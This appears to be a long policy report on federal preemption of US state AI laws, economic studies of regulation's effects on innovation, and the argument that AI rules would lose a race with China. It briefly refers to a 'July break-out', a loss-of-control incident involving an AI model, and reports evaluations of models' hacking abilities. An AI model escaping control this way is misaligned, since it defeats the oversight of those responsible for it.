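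In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, a coalition of advocacy groups warns that a few states could in effect set the standard for the whole country. This partly conflicts with the patchwork argument, since a company that follows California's rules everywhere has only one set of rules to follow. The objection is about democracy, because voters in Ohio have no say in what California's legislature decides.

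Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, replied at the same panel that states have acted because Congress has not. He called the states "laboratories of democracy" that can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on.

The argument that states can serve as laboratories works better for rules on companies that use AI than for rules on those that build it. If Colorado regulates hiring software and Utah does not, researchers can compare how job applicants fare in the two states. But a frontier developer usually sells the same model in all fifty states. If Illinois requires it to hire a safety auditor, people in Ohio get the audited model too, so researchers can't compare the two states to measure the rule's effect. States can still test how well a law is written. California's definition of an incident did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and other legislatures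 can now avoid that mistake.

### Floors and ceilings

Suppose a state requires developers to report serious incidents within 5 days, and Congress then passes a law that allows 15. A developer discovers an incident on 1 March.

- If the federal law is a ceiling, the state deadline no longer applies. The developer owes one report, to the federal agency, by 16 March.
- If the federal law is a floor, the state deadline survives because it is stricter. The developer must report to the state by 6 March and to the federal agency by 16 March.

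The federal deadline would override a state deadline of 30 days in both cases. If Congress said nothing about state law, the 5-day and 15-day deadlines would normally both apply, because a developer can meet both.

Under a federal floor, companies tend to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere. A company that must write a report for one state by 6 March gains little by waiting ten more days to send it to the federal government. A floor therefore removes weak state rules but doesn't give companies the single rulebook they want. A ceiling does, but states can't fix it if Congress drafts it badly. If SB 53's definition of an incident had been a national ceiling, New York could not have tried a better one.

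A floor is harder to apply when each law is stricter in a different way. Suppose the state's 5-day rule covers only incidents that injure someone, while the federal 15-day rule covers every loss of control. The state law sets a shorter deadline but covers fewer kinds of incidents, so it isn't obvious which law protects people more. A court could compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause, and the two methods might give different answers. A statute that creates a floor should say which method applies and who decides.

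### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's estimate has two parts. The smaller is $39 billion in savings on federal contracts. The government spends about $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years, and CCIA's own research puts the average productivity gain for workers who use AI at 15%. CCIA assumes that uniform rules would raise AI adoption by 20% in the firms that provide these services. Multiplying 15% by 20% gives a 3% gain, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

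The other $561 billion, about 94% of the total, is projected tax revenue. CCIA starts from a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget-modelling group, that AI will raise American productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035. That would add about $660 billion to GDP in 2035. Federal revenue averages 17.3% of GDP, so the Treasury would collect an extra $114 billion that year. Adding the smaller amounts for earlier years gives $561 billion.

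CCIA's calculation is wrong because it credits preemption with all of Penn Wharton's 1.5%, which is an estimate of AI's whole effect on the economy. This assumes that without preemption AI would add nothing to GDP before 2036. CCIA itself argues only that state laws would push most of the gains beyond the ten-year period.

A better calculation would multiply the $561 billion by the share of AI's gains that state laws would prevent. Nobody knows that share, but CCIA's work on contracts suggests one figure. If uniform rules raised adoption by 20%, and the gains rose by the same proportion, preemption would account for a sixth of the gains (20/120).

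| Share of AI's gains that state laws would prevent | Extra federal revenue through 2035 |
|---|---|
| All of it, as CCIA's calculation assumes | $561 billion |
| One-sixth, from CCIA's 20% adoption figure | $94 billion |
| One-twentieth | $28 billion |
| None | $0 |

The 20% is an assumption, so the $94 billion is only an illustration. An earlier estimate by the same economist shows how much the total depends on the inputs. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (May 2025) put the benefit at up to $269 billion. By November, CCIA had cut its estimate of contract savings from $65 billion to $39 billion because it assumed a smaller productivity gain from AI. It had raised its estimate of tax revenue from $204 billion to $561 billion because it used a different growth forecast and let the gains build up year by year. Neither change came from new evidence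 about what state laws cost.

The estimate also leaves out any harm that state laws prevent. It assumes that Congress would override every state law specific to AI, but the leading bill would override far fewer.

### From the moratorium to the FTC

The first serious attempt at preemption was the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws proposed in 2025. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, Senator Ted Cruz's first version would have bound every state directly. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, raised concerns. Cruz then tied the ban more closely to BEAD, a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. The think tank argued that the new wording probably put the whole sum at risk for states that kept their AI laws, not only the $500 million the bill added. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July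 2025, so it never became law.

The vote suggested that Congress would not override state laws without replacing them. LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that any new moratorium would probably need to include some substantive federal AI policy. President Trump still wanted quicker results. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*), and supporters tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill.

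Executive Order 14365 followed on 11 December, with its task force and its limits on leftover BEAD money. An executive order binds federal officials but not states. This one can make it expensive for a state to keep an AI law, but the law stays in force unless a court strikes it down or the state drops it.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework had no legal force. The Computer & Communications Industry Association welcomed it, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center called it light on protection, according to Broadband Breakfast.

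Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act in June as a discussion draft, which also has no legal force. It offered the kind of bargain LawAI had expected. Frontier developers would have national duties, and states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and preempt others. One of the others is California's AB 2013, which requires developers of every size to publish a summary of their training data. Under the draft, only frontier companies would still have to publish transparency reports. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft's text does not distinguish between federalizing a state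 law and preempting it.

Most of the criticism concerned the preemption rather than the duties. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze. Fiefia, who signed it, later called three years "a lifetime in AI".

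On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, which says that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law and does not bind courts or states. If the FTC adopts this one, its lawyers could make the argument in court, but a judge could reject it.

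### What happened in Colorado, Connecticut and Utah

None of these measures overrode a state law by itself, but federal pressure may still have had an effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act in court. Before a judge ruled, the legislature passed the lighter replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered but doesn't prove it, since a state can have its own reasons to simplify a law. Colorado had replaced the 2024 law by the time the FTC proposed its statement, which used that law as its example.

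A White House letter seems to have been enough to stop Utah's HB 286. The bill would have required safety plans, incident reports, and child protection plans for large chatbots that minors could foreseeably use, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. Its heaviest duties applied only to developers earning at least $500 million a year. The letter, which called the bill unfixable, had no legal force, but the bill died in a state Senate controlled by the president's own party. The bill's author, Fiefia, still beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast, and he plans to bring the bill back.

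Connecticut went the other way. CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May, warning of a fragmented regulatory environment. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lamont, a Democrat, signed it anyway. With only three states to compare, it's hard to separate the effect of federal pressure from that of party. Colorado, which gave way, also has a Democratic governor.

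### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| Tier | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
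| Large | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; pay for a yearly outside audit; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

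While the auditor checks only that the company follows its safety plan, the verifier judges whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A final suspension order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on new findings.

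The spending test changes who owes the full duties. Most of SB 53 does not apply to Birch, the invented start-up with $20 million in annual revenue and $1.5 billion in research spending. If those figures held for three years, the FRONTIER Act would treat Birch as a large developer. Cedar, with its small but dangerous model, would still not owe the full duties. The Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so it could not extend those duties to Cedar later.

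In some respects the bill is stricter than the state laws it would replace. California's deadline for incident reports would fall from 15 days to 72 hours. The federal definition of an incident includes loss of control of a model even if no one is hurt, so it would plausibly have covered the July break-out that SB 53 did not cover. The maximum fine is $1 million for each violation, as in California, but every day counts as a separate violation, so a month's delay could cost $30 million.

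The preemption clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States keep their general laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors and control over their own purchases. State attorneys general could also choose to receive incident reports and sue under the federal law. The narrower clause won over some opponents. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

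Three problems remain in the July text.

The clause would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but safety plans and audits would not become compulsory for a year. Verification would start even later, because it can't begin until the first verifier is licensed. In the meantime, a developer might not be legally required to give anyone a safety plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation raised this objection. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, asked Congress to leave state laws in place until the federal replacements are ready, which Congress could do by adding one sentence to the bill.

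The clause is also unclear about what it preempts. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but a lawyer for California could argue that duties already in force are not "new". The clause also protects every developer of an AI model, whereas the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. Read literally, it could stop a state from making Cedar report a serious incident even though no federal rule would require Cedar to. A court might read it more narrowly, because its headings refer to frontier AI.

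Finally, the preemption has no end date, whereas the June draft limited it to three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, adds that nothing ties the preemption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency requirements, for example on free-speech grounds, the ban on state requirements could survive. States would then be barred from setting rules without federal ones to replace them, as in the proposal that 99 senators rejected in 2025, though only in the three areas.

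### After the midterm elections

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a rewritten bill that would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, rather than a maximum. This would largely solve the first and third problems, since California could keep enforcing any stricter duty while the federal system was being built or if a court struck it down. It would also bring back much of the patchwork of state laws that the bill's industry supporters wanted to end. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month, so it isn't known who would decide which laws are more protective. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

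The July version is still in committee and will expire when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a House where Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173. The Senate will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans.

These majorities make a floor more likely to pass the House than a ceiling, but Democrats cannot enact a floor alone. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, four more than Democrats have. If President Trump vetoed a bill that left strict state laws standing, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, about 30 more votes than Democrats have in the House and 11 more than they have in the Senate. Democrats can also block any ceiling they dislike. Jung's conclusion that preemption will require bipartisan compromise therefore still holds, although he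 reached it when Republicans controlled both chambers.

Nobody on the 1 December panel predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass one, Schruers expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be, and Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, did not expect the president to sign a bill in that time. The states may move faster. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress is due to meet.

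## Measuring what regulation does to innovation and investment

CCIA's $600 billion estimate assumes that state AI laws slow adoption but does not measure by how much. Economists have measured the effects of other rules, mostly those governing employment and personal data. Their results give some idea of a rule's economic costs, but much less of its benefits.

### How a rule can slow innovation or speed it up

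A rule can reduce innovation by adding a fixed cost of compliance and by delaying products, which postpones both sales and what the company would have learned from its customers. Uncertainty about future rules can also reduce innovation, because an investor who can't tell whether a product will be legal in two years may fund a different one. And a rule can take away an input, as privacy law does when it limits the data a company may use.

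Regulation can also encourage innovation and investment, for example by building public trust, as Ng expects AI laws to do. A common standard can create a market large enough to justify investment. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of GSM, the mobile phone standard that Europe made compulsory. Nokia and Ericsson became world leaders in network equipment in the 1990s, while American companies backed several competing standards. Clear rules can reassure investors who would otherwise face vague liability. Strict rules can push companies to redesign wasteful processes.

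Several of these channels usually operate at once, so we need data as well as reasoning to tell whether a given rule helps or hurts on balance. We also need a good guess about what would have happened without the rule.

### French firms with 49 employees

French employment law becomes much more demanding when a company reaches 50 employees. The company must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses this jump to measure how regulation affects patenting, with data on 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007.

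In France, the share of firms with a patent rises almost in a straight line with firm size until just below 50 employees, where it drops. Above 50 it rises again, but less steeply. Aghion and colleagues did not find the same flattening in British or American data, which makes it more likely that the French rules are responsible.

Firms with 49 employees might still be unusual for some other reason, so the economists ran a second test on exporters. When Chinese demand for cars grows, a French firm that already sells cars to China gets a bigger market through no effort of its own. On average, a 10% bigger market led to about 1.1% more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less, which suggests they were reluctant to grow past the threshold.

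Their best-known result, that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by 5.7%, depends on a model in which the rules act like a tax on the profits of firms above the threshold. The line relating patents to firm size is 94.9% as steep above the threshold as below it. In the model, this ratio equals (1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)), where τ is the tax rate and η describes how quickly the returns to extra research spending diminish. Earlier research suggests that η is about 1.5, which makes the exponent 2. So 1 − τ is the square root of 0.949, and the tax is about 2.6% of profit. Comparing the model with and without that tax gives the 5.7% reduction, which is roughly the difference between growth of 1.7% and 1.6% a year.

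The figure is imprecise. The loss is 9.2% if η is 1.3 and 2.9% if η is 2. When the economists allowed for error in the two slopes, the middle half of their results ran from about 1% to 10.5%. The loss consists entirely of incremental patents, with no decline in radical ones, which they identified by later citations or unusually novel text. They attribute this to firms near the threshold wanting an invention big enough to carry them well past 50 employees. The model treats the rules purely as a tax, so it leaves out whatever workers gain from a safety committee.

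### Venture deals after GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It applies to firms anywhere in the world that handle the personal data of people in the EU, and the maximum fine for a large company is 4% of its global revenue.

In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) studied how the law affected venture deals, in which investors buy shares in young companies. They used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in Europe after the law and subtracts the change in the United States over the same months, so that a worldwide boom or slump cancels out. Their data run from January 2014 to April 2019, and they found 26.1% fewer monthly deals in the EU relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*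 (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher. The relative fall was larger for companies that depend heavily on data (about 31%) and for those up to three years old (30%), as one would expect if the law was the cause.

The method can overstate the law's effect because it double-counts investment that moves between the two places. Suppose Europe and the United States each start with 100 deals a month, and the law shifts ten from Europe to the United States. Europe has lost 10% of its deals, but the method shows a fall of 18% because it compares 90 deals with 110. This is less of a worry because the comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results. Johnson (2023) points out in a review of the field, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, that a shock that hit only Europe in 2018 would also look like an effect of GDPR.

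Estimates of the GDPR's effect on venture investment have changed as the data and methods improved. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) used only four months of data from after the GDPR took effect, and estimated that weekly deals fell by 17.6%. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to the end of 2019 and separated investors by location. It found that European deals led by American investors fell by 20.6%. Deals made by European investors fell by 13%, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change.

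A revised version by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) adds a third comparison, between industries that are more and less exposed to data rules. This controls for any slump that affected all European start-ups equally. In the exposed industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones still fell by 19.2% in relative terms. This is good evidence that GDPR made Americans warier of investing in Europe without a local partner. The evidence that European start-ups received a quarter less money overall is weaker, partly because the earlier version also found Americans joining more European-led deals.

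### The missing apps

The most dramatic result comes from Google's app store. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps there between 2016 and 2019 and concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of the apps on offer and cut new releases by 47.2%.

They had no group of apps outside the law's reach to compare these with, because an app from any country can have European users. Their estimates mostly compare the store before and after GDPR, which works only if nothing else important happened to the store in 2018. But researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out in reply that Google had begun its first large removal of outdated and poor-quality apps at about that time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day almost two months before GDPR took effect, and it is unlikely that thousands of developers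 all decided to leave at once. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no similar drop.

The Oxford criticism is more convincing about the removal of existing apps than about the fall in new ones. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't explain. On both stores the decline began before the law took effect. They think developers were anticipating the law, which is possible, but a maturing app market could produce the same pattern. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided against launching one. The survey supports a real effect but doesn't establish one as large as a third or a half. It could also understate the harm, since it reached only developers who were still in business.

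Their reasoning about the value of the missing apps is useful however many there were. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, higher costs would deter only the apps that nobody wanted. But the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total, so some of the missing apps would probably have been popular. Meyers and de Streel similarly note that few people considered OpenAI a global technology leader before it released ChatGPT. When success is this hard to predict, a rule that deters newcomers can do more harm than their apparent prospects suggest.

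### What the wider research on GDPR found

Johnson finds that most economic research on GDPR documents harm to companies, and that smaller ones usually suffered more. The market for the tools websites use to handle data became more concentrated soon after the law took effect, because sites dropped their smaller suppliers.

The evidence on innovation is mixed. In a German survey, 35% of firms said data protection rules hampered their innovation and 4.7% said the rules helped. One study found a 30% rise in patents among IT service firms, but with a wide margin of error. Another found that GDPR made German firms' innovation more incremental and less radical, whereas French employment law had the opposite effect. These differences suggest that regulation does not consistently suppress one type of invention.

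Johnson also warns that many companies did not fully comply. Websites cut the number of outside companies they shared data with in May 2018, but it returned to its earlier level within a few months. These studies therefore measure the law as companies obeyed it and regulators enforced it, which may differ a good deal from the law as written.

### Reading a headline figure

Whether the 26% figure shows that GDPR made Europe less competitive depends on what the researchers compared, which meaning of competitiveness they measured, and whether they counted any benefits.

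The 26% fall is relative to the American trend, so European start-ups didn't necessarily close a quarter fewer deals than the year before. If the number of European deals had stayed level while American deals grew by 35%, the relative fall would also be 26%.

The figure measures competitiveness by investment and start-ups, not by how widely European firms adopt new technology, and a country can adopt a great deal that others invented. The French patent study comes closest to measuring productivity. The figure, the patent study and the app study all leave out a country's share of frontier models and its military lead, the measures American politicians usually have in mind when they talk about a race with China.

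Researchers have mostly left out the benefits of regulation. Johnson thinks the GDPR literature has perhaps neglected what the law was meant to achieve, largely because privacy is hard to value. Whether a result looks good or bad can also depend on the reader's view. In GDPR's second year, European firms stored 26% less data on Microsoft's cloud service, relative to American firms. Someone worried about AI start-ups would consider that harmful, but one of the law's aims was to reduce the amount of personal data that companies hold.

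An invented example shows how much this omission matters. A country's start-ups raise €2 billion a year, and a new privacy law cuts this by 26%, or €520 million. The investors put that money into something else, so society loses only the extra value the start-ups would have created beyond that alternative. If that extra value is €0.50 per euro invested, the loss is €260 million a year. If other firms also learn a great deal from the start-ups, it might be €2 per euro, and the loss would be €1.04 billion a year.

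To estimate the benefit, Johnson cites a survey of Polish university students, who were willing to pay about €6.50 a month in total for four GDPR rights. Across 10 million people, that comes to €780 million a year. But students may not be typical, and people often say they would pay more than they would, so the true value could be a quarter of that, or €195 million.

| Net effect per year | Start-ups add €0.50 per euro | Start-ups add €2 per euro |
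|---|---|---|
| Privacy worth €780 million | Gain of €520 million | Loss of €260 million |
| Privacy worth €195 million | Loss of €65 million | Loss of €845 million |

Compliance costs would make all four results worse. The 26% fall in investment is compatible with either a large gain or a larger loss, and measuring it more precisely would do little to show which is right.

### The Porter hypothesis

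In 1991 the economist Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules could make companies more innovative. Meyers and de Streel distinguish three versions of this idea. In the narrow version, a rule only changes the direction of innovation. In the weak version, it causes some innovation that would not have happened otherwise. In the strong version, it raises productivity, so the benefits to the company can exceed the cost of complying.

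They consider the evidence for the narrow and weak versions reasonable, and the strong version more controversial. Their citations for the strong version include a 2024 meta-analysis by Wanli Zhang and colleagues of studies from many countries on the link between environmental regulation and green innovation. But a company can produce more green inventions and still be less productive overall, so this evidence fits the weak version better than the strong one. Jia, Jin and Wagman also cite older evidence against Porter, a 1997 study by Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer that found little connection between an industry's compliance costs and its patent applications.

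Tests of the hypothesis have often found that strictness helps only up to a point. A very weak rule creates paperwork without giving anyone a reason to change, while a very strict one makes firms leave the market. If AI rules work the same way, a duty to publish a safety plan would cost developers little but also do little to encourage better safety methods.

Meyers and de Streel found very little research testing the hypothesis on digital rules, and suspect these rules more often do harm. They think a rule is likely to encourage innovation only if it corrects a real market failure and companies have a workable alternative to what they do now. Carbon prices worked partly because firms could turn to renewable energy and more efficient machinery. European lawmakers hoped GDPR would similarly create a strong European industry in privacy technology, but the United States now leads in that field.

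Frontier AI seems to meet the first condition, because a developer would not bear all the losses from a catastrophe. Whether it meets the second depends on what the rule requires. Companies already know how to isolate test environments better, so a rule requiring them to do so could lead them to improve their methods. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, a rule requiring proof of safety is in effect a ban until somebody works out how.

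The paper argues against both general deregulation and the idea that regulation naturally drives innovation. Amazon, Microsoft and several national regulators supported or contributed to the project, so interested parties on both sides were involved.

### Bradford's explanation of Europe's lag

The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) recounts that Vice President JD Vance told the EU early in 2025 that it was "late to the race" in AI because of its digital regulations. According to a reviewer for Jotwell, the legal scholar Anu Bradford accepts that Europe has become a leader in regulation but denies that this explains why its technology sector is behind.

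*The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024) attributes the gap to deeper differences. Europe's capital markets are smaller and divided along national lines, so growing companies struggle to raise large sums. European bankruptcy laws are harder on founders who fail, which discourages risky ventures. The United States has been better at attracting talented people from abroad. A European start-up that wants to expand must deal with many languages and national legal systems, while an American one begins with a huge home market.

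Rough arithmetic supports Bradford, as it suggests that GDPR explains only a small part of the gap in venture investment between the EU and the United States. Jia and colleagues report that this investment averaged about 0.2% of GDP a year in the EU over the past decade and 0.7% in the United States. If GDPR had reduced the European figure by 26% every year, the figure without it would have been about 0.27%, which would close roughly a seventh of the gap. This assumption overstates the law's effect, because it was not in force for the whole decade. The timing also supports Bradford, since Google, Amazon and Facebook were dominant well before 2018, when GDPR took effect, although Europe had had a weaker data protection law since 1995.

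However, the argument compares two economies that differ in many ways, so nobody can say exactly how much each difference contributes. Some of those differences, such as bankruptcy codes, are also matters of law. Meyers and de Streel add that American companies can take bigger risks because they can dismiss staff more cheaply if a project fails. Someone persuaded by these explanations might therefore leave digital rules alone but still want to loosen others. The former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi, in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, blamed both a shortage of capital and regulatory burdens. These explanations are compatible, since GDPR could have reduced investment without being the main reason that Europe trails.

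### How little is known about AI-specific rules

All these studies concern data protection, employment or environmental law. There is very little evidence on how AI-specific rules affect investment, start-ups or release dates. Johnson describes a survey of AI start-ups in which GDPR led firms to create new positions, move resources and delete data, but GDPR is a general privacy law. Meyers and de Streel mention frequent complaints that the EU's AI Act creates disproportionate barriers for European developers, which may be right but don't measure the Act's effects.

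The effects of laws such as SB 53 are hard to measure, mainly because the laws are so new. Even if investment in Californian AI companies rises, this won't show that SB 53 was harmless, because investment might have risen faster without it.

Release dates may be a better measure of regulation's effects. A researcher could count the days between a model's launch in the United States and its launch in Europe, and see whether the gap grew when the AI Act's duties began to apply. But a company might also hold a model back because of GDPR or European competition law, so the researcher would need to know the reason for each delay. The method can't measure the effect of American state laws if a developer launches in every state on the same day.

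There are also too few frontier developers for ordinary statistics. Suppose eight companies each release about three models a year, or 24 in total. If releases vary at random, the total will commonly move by about five from year to year. A law that prevented five releases a year would cut output by a fifth, and a researcher could easily mistake this for chance. Any confident figure for the effect of frontier rules on innovation, whether large or zero, therefore relies mostly on assumptions.

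### Whether the findings apply to a few very large developers

GDPR applies to a large part of the economy, and the French rules apply to companies with at least 50 employees. A rule for frontier developers might apply to fewer than ten companies, so some of the mechanisms found in these studies should matter much less, though others might matter just as much.

Fixed costs matter least, because they are a tiny share of a large developer's revenue and a rule can exempt the small firms that GDPR hurt most. Meyers and de Streel recommend rules that bind only certain firms as a way to correct a market failure without burdening new entrants.

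Exemptions create thresholds, however, and a start-up approaching $500 million in revenue is in some ways like a French firm with 49 employees. It might hesitate to grow, but the 5.7% estimate would still be a poor guide to the damage. In the French model, the burden keeps growing with the company, as a works council's budget does when it is a share of payroll. About 80% of the estimated loss comes from firms of a given size doing less research, mostly because of this continuing tax. A safety plan costs roughly the same at $1 billion of revenue as at $10 billion, so it gives a company a reason to pause at the threshold but hardly any reason to stop growing after that. A levy on revenue would be closer to the French case.

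Much of GDPR's effect came from restricting data, an input that companies relied on. Among the German app developers who relied on advertising, 38% said their revenue fell under the new rules. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't take away data or computing power, so this finding doesn't apply to them. It would be more relevant to the Sanders-Casar pause, which restricts large training runs directly.

Uncertainty is the most likely way for a frontier rule to affect companies it exempts. In 2018, many start-ups depended on how Google, Apple and Facebook would comply with GDPR, and some of these platforms announced their plans only around the deadline. A start-up that builds its product on a frontier model depends on the model's developer in a similar way. If a new rule leads the developer to postpone a release or remove a feature, the start-up has to change its own plans even though the rule exempts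 it.

None of these studies tested the delay that licensing causes, because neither GDPR nor French employment law makes a company wait for approval before selling a product. Drug regulation does, and Meyers and de Streel cite Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 American drug law to show how such requirements can slow new products. Approval times for medicines would be a better starting point for estimating the burden of an AI licence than the 26% or 5.7% figures, although AI models differ from drugs in the way Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

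## Testing the claim that regulation would lose the race with China

American politicians who oppose AI rules often argue that such rules would let China get ahead in frontier models and military power. Their argument has five premises:

1. The United States and China are in a race, and being ahead brings a large benefit.
2. The American lead is short.
3. Rules slow American developers down.
4. China will not slow down too.
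5. Losing would be worse than the risks of going fast.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", stresses the second and third premises. In June 2026 he warned that the United States could lose its lead of six to nine months through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance telling a Paris summit in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vance's warning that if America paused, people might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stating the fifth premise, that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment (AI whose goals do not quite match ours).

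The American delegation took the third premise to a G20 meeting around the start of September 2026. Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to the president, asked other governments to sign the "Carolina Principles", under which they would apply existing law to AI and write new rules only for genuinely novel situations. TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* adds that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, used the same event to urge governments to set up safety testing. Reuters reported that China had signed up, though China had not confirmed it. The appeal fits the race argument awkwardly, because if rules slow a country down, the United States would lose an advantage by persuading its rivals to regulate less. American companies would still gain easier access to foreign markets.

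### How far behind China is

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It gave American and Chinese models the same tasks in hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

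DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models only two months old. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have trained on. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the agency may have its own political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while an independent index shows it holding steady.

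Other estimates are close to CAISI's. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* would add about two months, because American companies often keep their best models in-house longer before release.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index seems to contradict all this. According to Business Today (2026), it found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March. That percentage comes from a leaderboard where users choose between two models' answers. If the leader scores 1,500 points, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, which on the usual scale means users would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. People asking everyday questions may hardly notice a difference that matters a great deal on hard tasks.

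Hacking is one of those tasks. In July the British and American testing institutes examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results. On 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, the leading American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 completed the simulated 32-step network attack once in ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, one more than Claude Opus 4.6 in the British institute's earlier test. Premise two is therefore roughly right, though the lead is months rather than years.

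### A delay and a slowdown

Suppose the lead is eight months. One possible rule makes developers submit each new model for a 30-day review before release. Another slows development itself by 10%, for example by limiting the computing power developers may use. Assume for now that China continues at the same pace.

| Rule | Public lead after two years | Public lead after four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 8 months |
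| 30-day review of each model | 7 months | 7 months |
| Development 10% slower | 5.6 months | 3.2 months |

The review shortens the lead by one month in total. Each model reaches the public a month late, but the developer can use it internally and work on its successor in the meantime, so the delays do not add up. Under the slowdown, the loss grows over time. The developer makes only 21.6 months' worth of progress in 24 months, which shortens the lead by 2.4 months, and the whole lead would be gone after six years and eight months. A complete pause shortens the lead by a month for every month it lasts. Eight months of the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would use up the lead if China kept going.

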